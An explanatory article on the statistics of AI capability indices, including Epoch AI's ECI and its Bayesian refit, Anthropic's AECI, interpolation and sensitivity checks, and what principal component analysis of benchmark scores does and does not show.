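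The standardised slope also depends on the length of the window. With constant growth, it is 1.15 a year over three years and 0.87 over four, so restandardising an index each year would make progress appear to slow down. Standardising does preserve a bend within a single series, because it divides the slopes before and after the breakpoint by the same number.

Rescaling each series to run from 0 to 1 has a similar effect, because every steady trend then has a slope of 1/T. Fixed reference points, like the ones Artificial Analysis uses for Elo ratings, at least stop old values from changing when new data arrive. For quantities on a log scale, it is simpler not to standardise, because doublings are already a common unit.

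### Filling in missing dates

The components of a mixed index are also updated on different dates. A company may publish usage figures every month, but a new frontier score appears only when a developer releases a better model. To get a value for every month, analysts often interpolate, usually by drawing a straight line between known points.

Suppose a series has 6 model releases over three years, and an analyst interpolates it to 36 monthly values. Only 6 of those values contain information about the models. If a statistical program treats all 36 as independent, the trend will seem roughly √6, or 2.4, times as precise as it is, and chance variation between releases may then look like a real change of slope. The OECD handbook warns that filling each gap with a single value understates uncertainty. It describes an alternative called multiple imputation, in which the analyst fills the gaps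 many times with different plausible values and checks how much the result varies.

Interpolation also changes when progress seems to happen. If one model comes out in January and a much better one in June, drawing a line between their scores spreads the improvement over February to May, before the public had the better model. Carrying January's score forward until June puts the whole jump in June. The choice of method could move a breakpoint by several months.

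The analyst cannot interpolate the time horizon for the most recent months, because there is no later release to interpolate towards. If the analyst holds the time horizon at its last value while compute and usage keep growing, the equal-weight index in the example slows from 2.19 to 1.19 doublings a year. The index then jumps at the next release, and neither the slowdown nor the jump reflects the pace of AI development.

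### Checking whether the choices matter

A sensitivity check repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion still holds. The OECD handbook recommends testing how an index is affected by the choice of scaling, weights and method for filling in missing data. One common method is to draw many sets of weights at random and report the spread of results. Barr checks the AITG's weights this way.

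Analysts can also check a result by swapping the whole index for another. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the ECI to measure how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the frontier, and found a median gap of 10.45 points. It also used two other scales as checks, the Artificial Analysis index and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by Elo rating. This is a more demanding check than changing weights because the other scales use different data as well as different rules, though all three measure capability.

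The slope ratio is the result to check in an index meant to detect acceleration. Recalculating it with one component left out at a time is often enough to show where a bend comes from. In the example with three components, the equal-weight slope ratio is 1.24. It rises to 1.39 without compute and 1.35 without usage, but falls to exactly 1 without the time horizon. All the evidence of acceleration therefore comes from the time horizon, and adding the other two components does not strengthen it.

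## How does the Epoch Capabilities Index put different benchmarks on one scale?

Epoch AI calculates the ECI by estimating the capability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, without a table of weights like the one behind the Artificial Analysis index. Ho and colleagues developed the method, which closely resembles item response theory (IRT). Education researchers use IRT to compare students who sat different exams, estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty at the same time.

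### The formula

Ho and colleagues predict the score of model m on benchmark b with one formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the capability of the model. This is the number that becomes its ECI score.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, in the same units as capability.
- α_b is the slope of the benchmark, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 and has the shape of an S-curve.

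Because σ(0) = 0.5, a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Inverting the formula gives logit(score) = α_b · (C_m − D_b). On each benchmark, the logit of the score rises linearly with capability, with a slope and intercept specific to that benchmark.

The slope reflects how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a narrow range of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes differ.

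| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

If the frontier rises by 14 points a year on the index, the top score takes about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML.

"Difficulty" here means difficulty for AI. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that the method compares language models only with one another. A puzzle that most people find easy gets a high difficulty if most models fail it.

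### How shared models link benchmarks

To see how the linking works, suppose models P, Q and R have each been tested on an easy benchmark, E, or a hard one, H, and only Q has been tested on both.

| Model | Score on E | Score on H | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | – | 73% |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 57.5% |
| R | – | 50% | 50% |

The averages put P first and R last. To apply the formula, suppose that both slopes are 1 and set the difficulty of E to 0. The rest follows, with rounded logits:

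1. P's 73% on E has a logit of 1, so P's capability is 1.
2. Q's 88% on E has a logit of 2, so Q's capability is 2.
3. Q's 27% on H has a logit of −1, so the difficulty of H is 1 more than Q's capability, which makes it 3.
4. R's 50% on H has a logit of 0, so R's capability equals the difficulty of H, 3.

The order is now reversed, with R first and P last. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 95% for R on E and about 12% for P on H.

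The example's estimate of R's lead over P depends entirely on Q. If a lucky run had raised Q's score on H from 27% to 35%, the estimated difficulty of H and capability of R would both have fallen from 3 to 2.6, even though R's score had not changed.

The assumed slopes matter even more. If the slope of H were 0.5, Q's 27% would put H two units above Q, at 4, and R would also be at 4. If the three models came out a year apart, a slope of 1 gives steady progress of one unit a year, while a slope of 0.5 makes progress from Q to R twice as fast as from P to Q. Both slopes fit the four scores equally well. Testing P on H could help to decide between them, because P should get 12% if the slope is 1 and 18% if it is 0.5. Testing older models on new benchmarks is therefore useful, even when nobody expects them to do well.

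The links between real benchmarks can also be weak. Epoch AI published data from an early edition of the ECI for three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school-level word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath. GPT-5 links OTIS Mock AIME to FrontierMath, with scores of 87% and 25%. Five models link GSM8K to OTIS Mock AIME, but all of them scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4, for example, scored 92% and 1%. These scores lie near the flat ends of the two S-curves, where a small error in the score causes a large error in the capability estimate. The index can still place GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME on one scale because these models also took other tests of intermediate difficulty.

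### How the fit works

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would have. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks.

There are 255 unknowns: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and real scores, a method known as least squares. The calculation takes a few seconds.

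Least squares alone can produce estimates that grow without limit. If every model scored zero on a benchmark, for example, raising its estimated difficulty would always improve the fit slightly. Ho and colleagues prevent this with regularisation, which adds a small penalty for large values.

The data do not include release dates or training compute, so if capability rises in a straight line over time, that trend is not an assumption of the method.

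The ECI has no explicit weights, but some scores influence it more than others. When a model scores about 50% on ARC-AGI, one extra ECI point should raise its score by about 5 percentage points. When it scores 99%, an extra point should raise the score by only 0.2 points. The fit can therefore change the estimated capability of a model with a 99% score considerably without adding much error on that benchmark, so the model's ECI score depends mostly on harder tests. Artificial Analysis has to remove a saturated test from its index by hand, but in the ECI such a test automatically loses most of its influence on strong models' scores.

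### Why two models have fixed scores

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Its predictions therefore stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Because the data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, researchers have to choose both.

Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The public index's fixed scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 give an approximate conversion:

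ECI ≈ 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

One unit on the older scale equals about 24 ECI points. This conversion gives GPT-4 a score of 125, close to its score of 125.7 in the early edition of the public index.

Epoch AI fixes the scores of these two models, so those scores have no margin of error on the ECI scale. The interval around any other model's score shows the uncertainty in its position relative to these two. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two fixed points as new models and benchmarks arrive.

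### The Bayesian version

On 4 November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI announced a new way of fitting the ECI. It keeps the formula but replaces least squares with a Bayesian model, which gives a probability distribution for each capability, difficulty and slope. An AI model's published ECI is now the mean of its capability distribution, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing its capability.

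The main gain is in the margins of error. Ho and colleagues had drawn theirs by moving one estimate until the total error of the fit rose by 5%, which is a rather arbitrary rule. The Bayesian version estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100%. For an expected score μ, the standard deviation of the real score is

2σ_b · √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's noise level, a number unrelated to the function σ. One extra point of capability changes the expected score by α_b · μ(1 − μ). Dividing the first expression by the second shows roughly how precisely a single score locates a model:

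uncertainty in capability ≈ 2σ_b / (α_b · √(μ(1 − μ)))

For a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1 and a slope of 0.2, a score of 50% locates a model to within about 2 ECI points either way. The margin grows to 3.3 points at a score of 90% and to 10 points at 99%. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

The new method may be part of the reason GPT-6 Astra's score rose three points between September and November, although new test results could also have contributed.

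Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current fit, up from about 40 in earlier editions, and scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, it relies on the developers' figures.

Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for known errors in the tests. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so a score of 40% on those tiers becomes 70% (40 divided by 57).

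### How well one number predicts

Ho and colleagues checked the fit with R², the share of the variation in a set of results that a prediction accounts for. An R² of 1 means every prediction is exact, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. One number per model therefore accounts for most of the differences between models on a typical benchmark with plenty of data, though some developers' models do consistently better or worse than predicted on certain kinds of task.

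Those figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy because they describe scores used in the fit. In a stricter test, Ho and colleagues repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was about 10 percentage points, and the R² was 0.86. This R² covers all benchmarks together, so it partly reflects the easy prediction that models will do worse on harder benchmarks.

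Replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% gave nearly the same result on the same test (0.87). The data therefore support a common scale much better than they support the exact shape of the curve.

A comparison with METR's time horizons tests whether the scale means anything beyond the benchmarks behind it. Ho and colleagues took the models for which METR had published horizons, used about 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the log of the time horizon, and tested the line on the others. The R² was 0.85. The fitted relationship is

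time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives about three hours for GPT-5, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with one benchmark at a time, but only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had enough models in common with METR's data. The median R² across those 18 was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, a high R² is much more likely to occur by chance.

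The agreement is encouraging, but both measures have risen steadily since 2023, so they would correlate to some extent even if they measured unrelated things. Repeating the test today would also be partly circular, because the ECI now includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks.

### How the choice of benchmarks affects the index

Ho and colleagues refitted their index 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The median growth in capability was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend doesn't seem to depend on any small group of benchmarks.

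However, leaving out benchmarks at random cannot correct a bias that runs through the whole collection. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. By a rough count, 16 of the current 59 benchmarks test mathematics or coding. The share rises to 15 of 45 without the older tests that rely on developers' figures, and most of those tests no longer separate frontier models. A random subset would have about the same proportion. If AI has improved faster in these fields than in others, the ECI overstates the general pace, and every refit will overstate it by a similar amount.

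Epoch AI responds partly by widening the collection. It looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and the list now includes GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which both test professional work. Ho and colleagues also note that anyone who distrusts the mixture can refit the index with different benchmarks or give more weight to the ones they prefer. Refitting can reveal the bias in a mixture, but it does not show which mixture is right.

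IRT normally uses the result of each individual question, but Ho and colleagues use only the overall score on each benchmark, because many sources publish nothing else. So MMLU, with its roughly 16,000 questions, enters the fit as one score per model, just like a test with a hundred. As a result, dividing one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the questions and answers stay the same. Suppose that three of a model's benchmarks imply an ECI of 150 and a fourth implies 160. If all four have equal influence, the result is 152.5. Splitting the fourth in two raises it to 154, and that 1.5-point difference is more than a month of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

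Several pairs on the current list come close to this problem, including two groups of FrontierMath tiers and two generations of ARC-AGI. The two tests in each pair differ in difficulty, so the second still adds information. Ho and colleagues suggest collecting question-level results, which would remove the problem, but such results are not available for many benchmarks.

When a very hard benchmark is new, most models are at the flat bottom of its curve, so we can tell from their scores that it is hard, but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think that their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. The newest models' index scores depend most on the hardest benchmarks, so an error in these difficulty estimates would affect measurements of acceleration by distorting the end of the trend line while barely changing the rest.

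More models and more hard tests are the main remedy. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI added seven benchmarks to the ECI in one batch in the summer of 2026. The Bayesian intervals widen when a model has few informative scores, so readers can at least see the problem.

**Different test conditions.** Epoch AI runs its own tests consistently, but outside sources use different prompts, software tools and amounts of computing power. When a model has several scores on the same benchmark, Epoch AI takes the highest, because the index is meant to reflect the upper end of what a model can do. A model can therefore gain ECI points by thinking for longer, regardless of the added cost to the user.

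Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that its own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce this bias because they report both good and bad results. It acknowledges that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make the models look more capable than they are.

Ho and colleagues looked for evidence of such training. They estimated models' capabilities separately from nine recent benchmarks that leading developers quote in their announcements and from ten that they do not. The estimates from the quoted benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to less than three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences almost as large, so this difference could easily be due to chance. But with so few benchmarks, the test could also have missed a moderate effect.

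### How Anthropic's version differs

Anthropic introduced the AECI in 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the new model's abilities and risks. The first version applied Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic wanted to see whether its own models were improving faster than before.

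The extra benchmarks only partly relieve the shortage of hard benchmarks, which also affects the ECI. Most benchmarks in the AECI were still below Claude Mythos Preview's level, so the model's score had a wide margin of error.

An AECI value is not comparable with an ECI value, even for the same model, because the two indices draw on different benchmarks and so give different weight to different skills. Few models and tests also appear in both Anthropic's internal results and the public data. An error in these shared results could move Anthropic's models up or down relative to those of its competitors, just as a single lucky score for model Q moved every model measured only on benchmark H in the invented example. Such an error should affect comparisons among Anthropic's own models less, because they have many internal tests in common.

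Anthropic also made a mistake with the fixed points. According to the blog post *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the first version assigned 130 to the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI assigns it to the June release. The two releases were about 3.6 points apart on the early public index. Anthropic corrected this in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, so AECI values from the first version are not comparable with those in that card either. The mistake shifted and stretched the scale, but this does not affect the ratio of two slopes.

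The same post compared AECI values, read off Anthropic's chart, with the log of METR's time horizons and found an R² above 0.99. The fitted line predicted a horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's tests were unreliable above 16 hours, so they can't confirm or rule out the prediction.

Anthropic says that benchmark selection is the greatest source of uncertainty in the AECI. Another equally reasonable set of benchmarks could make Claude Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Anthropic used the benchmarks its staff already tracked, and acknowledges that this is also a selection. To estimate the effect, it refitted the index 100 times with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This check has the same limitation as the random omissions by Ho and colleagues. Outsiders can reproduce the method with public scores, but they cannot try other selections of the internal benchmarks because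 Anthropic has not published them.

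## Does one number describe what models can do?

The ECI gives each model a single capability score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything a model can do, but they wanted to see whether the simplest approach would be useful. Principal component analysis (PCA) can show how much information this approach leaves out. It replaces many correlated measures with a few weighted sums that keep as much of their variance, or spread, as possible. If one sum keeps nearly all the variance, one number describes the differences between models well.

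The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The calculation does not use release dates, unlike a PCA of measures that change over time.

### How PCA works

Suppose that five models have taken two benchmarks, A and B.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | A, standardised | B, standardised | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 20% | 55% | −1.26 | −0.63 | −1.34 | −0.45 |
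| W | 30% | 50% | −0.63 | −1.26 | −1.34 | 0.45 |
| X | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 50% | 70% | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.34 | −0.45 |
| Z | 60% | 65% | 1.26 | 0.63 | 1.34 | 0.45 |

The calculation has five steps:

1. **Centre the scores.** Subtract each benchmark's mean (40% for A and 60% for B).
2. **Scale them.** Divide by each benchmark's standard deviation (15.8 points for A and 7.9 for B). Otherwise A would count for more just because its scores are more spread out.
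3. **Calculate the correlation matrix.** This is a table of the correlations between all pairs of benchmarks. A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the rows of the matrix are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1).
4. **Find the eigenvectors.** These are sets of weights that keep their proportions when we multiply them by the matrix. The weights (1, 1) become (1.8, 1.8), so their eigenvalue is 1.8. The weights (1, −1) become (0.2, −0.2), so their eigenvalue is 0.2.
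5. **Calculate the shares of variance.** Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, which makes a total of 2. The first component, PC1, accounts for 1.8 / 2, or 90%, and PC2 accounts for the other 10%.

PC1 is the sum of the two standardised scores and PC2 is their difference, each divided by √2 so that the squared weights add up to 1. V and W have the same PC1, although V is better at B and W is better at A. An index based on PC1 alone would not show that difference, which PC2 captures.

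If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the share of PC1 is

r + (1 − r) / K

The first principal component (PC1) accounts for 10% of the variance across ten uncorrelated benchmarks, and 73% if every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7. A large PC1 share therefore mostly reflects strong correlations between the benchmarks and doesn't explain what causes them.

Many studies use a related method called factor analysis. Unlike PCA, factor analysis separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025). Percentages from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

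### General capability and "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Burnham applied PCA to the data behind the ECI. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. PCA needs a complete table, so Burnham estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases in the data.

PC1 captured about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. A model with a high PC1 score therefore tends to do well on most of the benchmarks.

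PC2 had positive weights for tests in which a model works as an agent, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It had negative weights for two vision tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and for FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). The five models with the highest PC2 scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham therefore named the component "Claudiness" and linked it to Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

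Burnham tested whether these components could be noise by comparing them with components from random tables of the same shape, a method called parallel analysis. PC1 was much larger than chance would produce, PC2 was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

The errors of the ECI's own formula show a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the software test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Both analyses use Epoch AI's data, so they are not independent evidence, but they suggest that developers' priorities affect what models do well in ways that a single score doesn't capture.

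### How many dimensions other studies find

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether language models have one main ability or several. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) identified three correlated abilities: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain with a single ability. However, the statistical fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models.

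*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes two larger studies from 2024. Ilić and Gignac tried to group benchmarks by human abilities such as fluid reasoning but could not get an acceptable fit, so they settled on a general factor plus a narrower one for reading, writing and knowledge. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used the first three principal components as a profile of each model's capabilities. Within a family of models, they modeled each component as a linear function of the log of training compute.

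Several studies also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found such a factor in data from Artificial Analysis and concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger one in five older benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found one in tests of creativity alone.

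| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto | 77 | 7 | About 80% (PC1) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (general factor) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% (one factor) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (PC1) |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 82% (one factor) |

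For comparison, Krakauer notes that the first component of human intelligence tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance.

A dominant factor can coexist with narrower skills. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed how more than 4,000 open models answered individual questions. They preferred a description with one general factor and a smaller factor for each of the six benchmarks.

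Krakauer also looked for narrower skills by removing PC1 and examining the remaining correlations between benchmarks. Most were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer took as a sign of specialisation. But PC1 weighted the benchmarks almost equally, so removing it made each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero. With five benchmarks, this alone forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The two pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative: MATH with GPQA Diamond, which both test difficult reasoning, and GSM8K (school arithmetic) with HumanEval (coding).

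Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived. PC1 accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released since September 2024. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change.

### What could produce a large first component

Burnham describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

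Psychologists have had a similar dispute about human intelligence. As Krakauer recounts, Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of skills. For example, suppose models have 100 unrelated skills and each benchmark depends equally on 80 of them, chosen at random. Any two benchmarks would share about 64 skills, which gives a correlation of 64/80, or 0.8. With two benchmarks, PC1 would account for 90% of the variance, as in the example above, even though the models have no general ability.

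**Model size.** Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so a general factor may largely reflect size. Hardy and colleagues found that their general factor rose strongly and consistently with the log of the parameter count. Most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly changed with size.

Kearns argues that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. In scores from 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks, a standard factor analysis found one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. When Kearns transformed the scores with a version of the logit and included size in the analysis, the largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But transforming the scores without including size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor broke up mainly because of the transformation.

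A simpler check by Kearns also suggests that size is only part of the explanation. Removing the effect of size from each task's scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Training a larger model may also be one way to raise general ability, so size and general ability could both explain the correlation. Outsiders cannot repeat the size check on the leading closed models, whose sizes are mostly secret.

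**Release dates.** New models are usually better than old ones at almost everything, so benchmark scores will correlate strongly in a sample that covers many years. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher.

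Krakauer estimated this effect by subtracting a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores. PC1's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Relative to their release date, models that did well on one benchmark therefore still tended to do well on the others.

**Shared training data.** Developers train their models on overlapping internet text, and they know which benchmarks others will use to judge them. Krakauer points out that both could make benchmark scores correlate without any common mechanism. Large samples do not solve this problem. According to Hardy and colleagues, many entries in their data are modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 models provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent ones would.

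**Similar benchmarks.** A set of tests that all require the same skill will produce a large PC1 even if other skills vary independently. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that studies have reached conflicting conclusions partly because their tests cover too few aspects of intelligence. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because benchmarks of different kinds also correlate fairly well. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

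Burnham proposes a more demanding test, which is to find an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on and see whether general capability predicts the results. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) comes close to this by asking models to forecast events in simulated worlds. Its strongest correlation with the ECI, across 31 models, was about 0.63. General capability therefore partly predicts performance on this unfamiliar task, but leaves much of the variation unexplained. The result also does not distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, because developers may have trained the same models on many skills that help with forecasting.

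The creativity results also suggest there may be more than one broad ability. When *AGC-Bench* removed the effect of fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), the creativity factor still explained 77% of the variance, down from 82%. Either creativity is largely separate from reasoning, or the measure of reasoning missed part of what the creativity tests share.

### Four axes instead of one

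A single scale works worst when it compares people with AI models. Most people find ARC-AGI's visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single ability score cannot rank people above a model on one test and below it on the other.

A Bayesian version of the ECI from the summer of 2026 therefore gives every test-taker four abilities. It includes nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. Each benchmark has four weights, λ₁ to λ₄, which set how much each ability matters. With θ₁ to θ₄ for the abilities, d for difficulty and c for the score expected from guessing, the formula is

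expected score = c + (1 − c) · σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)

Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, because the formula adds them together. The analysis produced the following axes:

| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Biology, chemistry and advanced science questions | Above every human level |
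| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | Mostly saturated tests from before mid-2024 | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on the newest models |

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. Some of this improvement must come from including people, whose strengths differ greatly from those of AI, so it does not show that ranking AI models alone requires four numbers.

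The axes also depend on assumptions. Only 6% of the table has scores, and without extra information, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. The axes matched across runs only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, and those runs put the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence.

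### How far the indices agree

Researchers use a rank correlation to measure how closely two indices agree in ranking models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with six other measures, including the ECI, across 20 models. Rank correlations with the index ranged from 0.75, for LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ratings based on users' votes, to 0.97, for GPQA Diamond and Artificial Analysis' own coding index.

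But one of the six measures was the model's release date. Ordering the 20 models by release date, without testing them, therefore gives a rank correlation of at least 0.75 with the index. High agreement is weak evidence of a shared ability when the models span several generations.

Other comparisons gave similar figures. Gringras and Salahshoor found a rank correlation of 0.92 between the ECI and Arena ratings. *AI GameStore* (2026), which tests models on games, found 0.94 between its overall ranking and the Artificial Analysis index, but it covered only seven models.

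Two rankings can also agree closely overall but disagree about the top models. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the open models by their general factor, the new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original leaderboard, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. This disagreement matters most for frontier trends, because they track the top models.

Two indices can have a perfect rank correlation and still disagree about whether progress is accelerating. If three successive models score 1, 2 and 3 on one index and 1, 2 and 10 on the other, the rankings are identical, but only the second index shows progress speeding up.

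### Prediction without a general ability

People who use a single score can reply that it doesn't have to represent a real ability inside the model. A consumer price index is useful even though no single force sets all prices. Krakauer similarly says that a general factor of intelligence can be a statistical regularity without being a cause. By this standard, a composite index is good if it predicts results that weren't used to set its weights or calculate its scores.

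Single scores have some predictive power. Ho and colleagues' estimates predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used their components to predict stronger models' performance on complex tasks from weaker models' results.

Kearns compared how well model size and principal components predict results on 19 reasoning tasks. He held out one task at a time, fitted a prediction to the weaker 80% of results on that task, and then predicted the best 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 with size alone and 1.47 with five principal components, so the components contained useful information that size did not. Kearns' own method had an error of 1.16, but its advantage over PCA was not statistically significant.

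These predictions depend on skills continuing to improve together. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. If Burnham's contingent world is closer to the truth, general progress also depends on developers continuing to pay for improvement in each skill. The index could then rise faster because developers had invested more in the skills it covers, even if skills that nobody had trained or tested improved little.

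## What does principal component analysis show when every series is rising?

Burnham, Krakauer and others used PCA to compare models with one another. An analyst can also apply it to a table with a row for each month and a column for each metric, such as the logs of training compute, time horizon and number of users. PC1 is then a single line over time, which could serve as a composite index. PCA sets the weights, so nobody has to defend a judgement about how much users should count relative to compute. If PC1 accounts for 96% of the variance, that might also be taken as evidence that the metrics all measure one thing, AI progress.

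However, PCA would give about 96% for almost any four quantities that rose steadily over the same years, even unrelated ones.

### Why PC1 is mostly the calendar

Suppose that each of p metrics follows a straight line on its own scale, plus some noise, and that the noise in one metric is unrelated to the noise in the others. Let R² be the share of each metric's variance that the straight line accounts for. After standardising, the value of metric i in month t is

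z_i(t) = R · s(t) + √(1 − R²) · e_i(t)

where s(t) is the date itself, standardised, and e_i(t) is the metric's own noise, with a variance of 1. The share of PC1 follows in four steps:

1. The correlation between two standardised metrics is the average of their product, z_i · z_j.
2. The noise terms are unrelated to each other and to the date, so their products average out to zero. Only R² · s(t)² remains, and s(t)² has an average of 1. Every pair of metrics therefore has a correlation of R².
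3. The correlation matrix has 1 on its diagonal and R² everywhere else. Multiplying it by equal weights (1, 1, …, 1) gives 1 + (p − 1)R² in every position, so this is the largest eigenvalue.
4. The total variance is p, so the share of PC1 is (1 + (p − 1)R²) / p.

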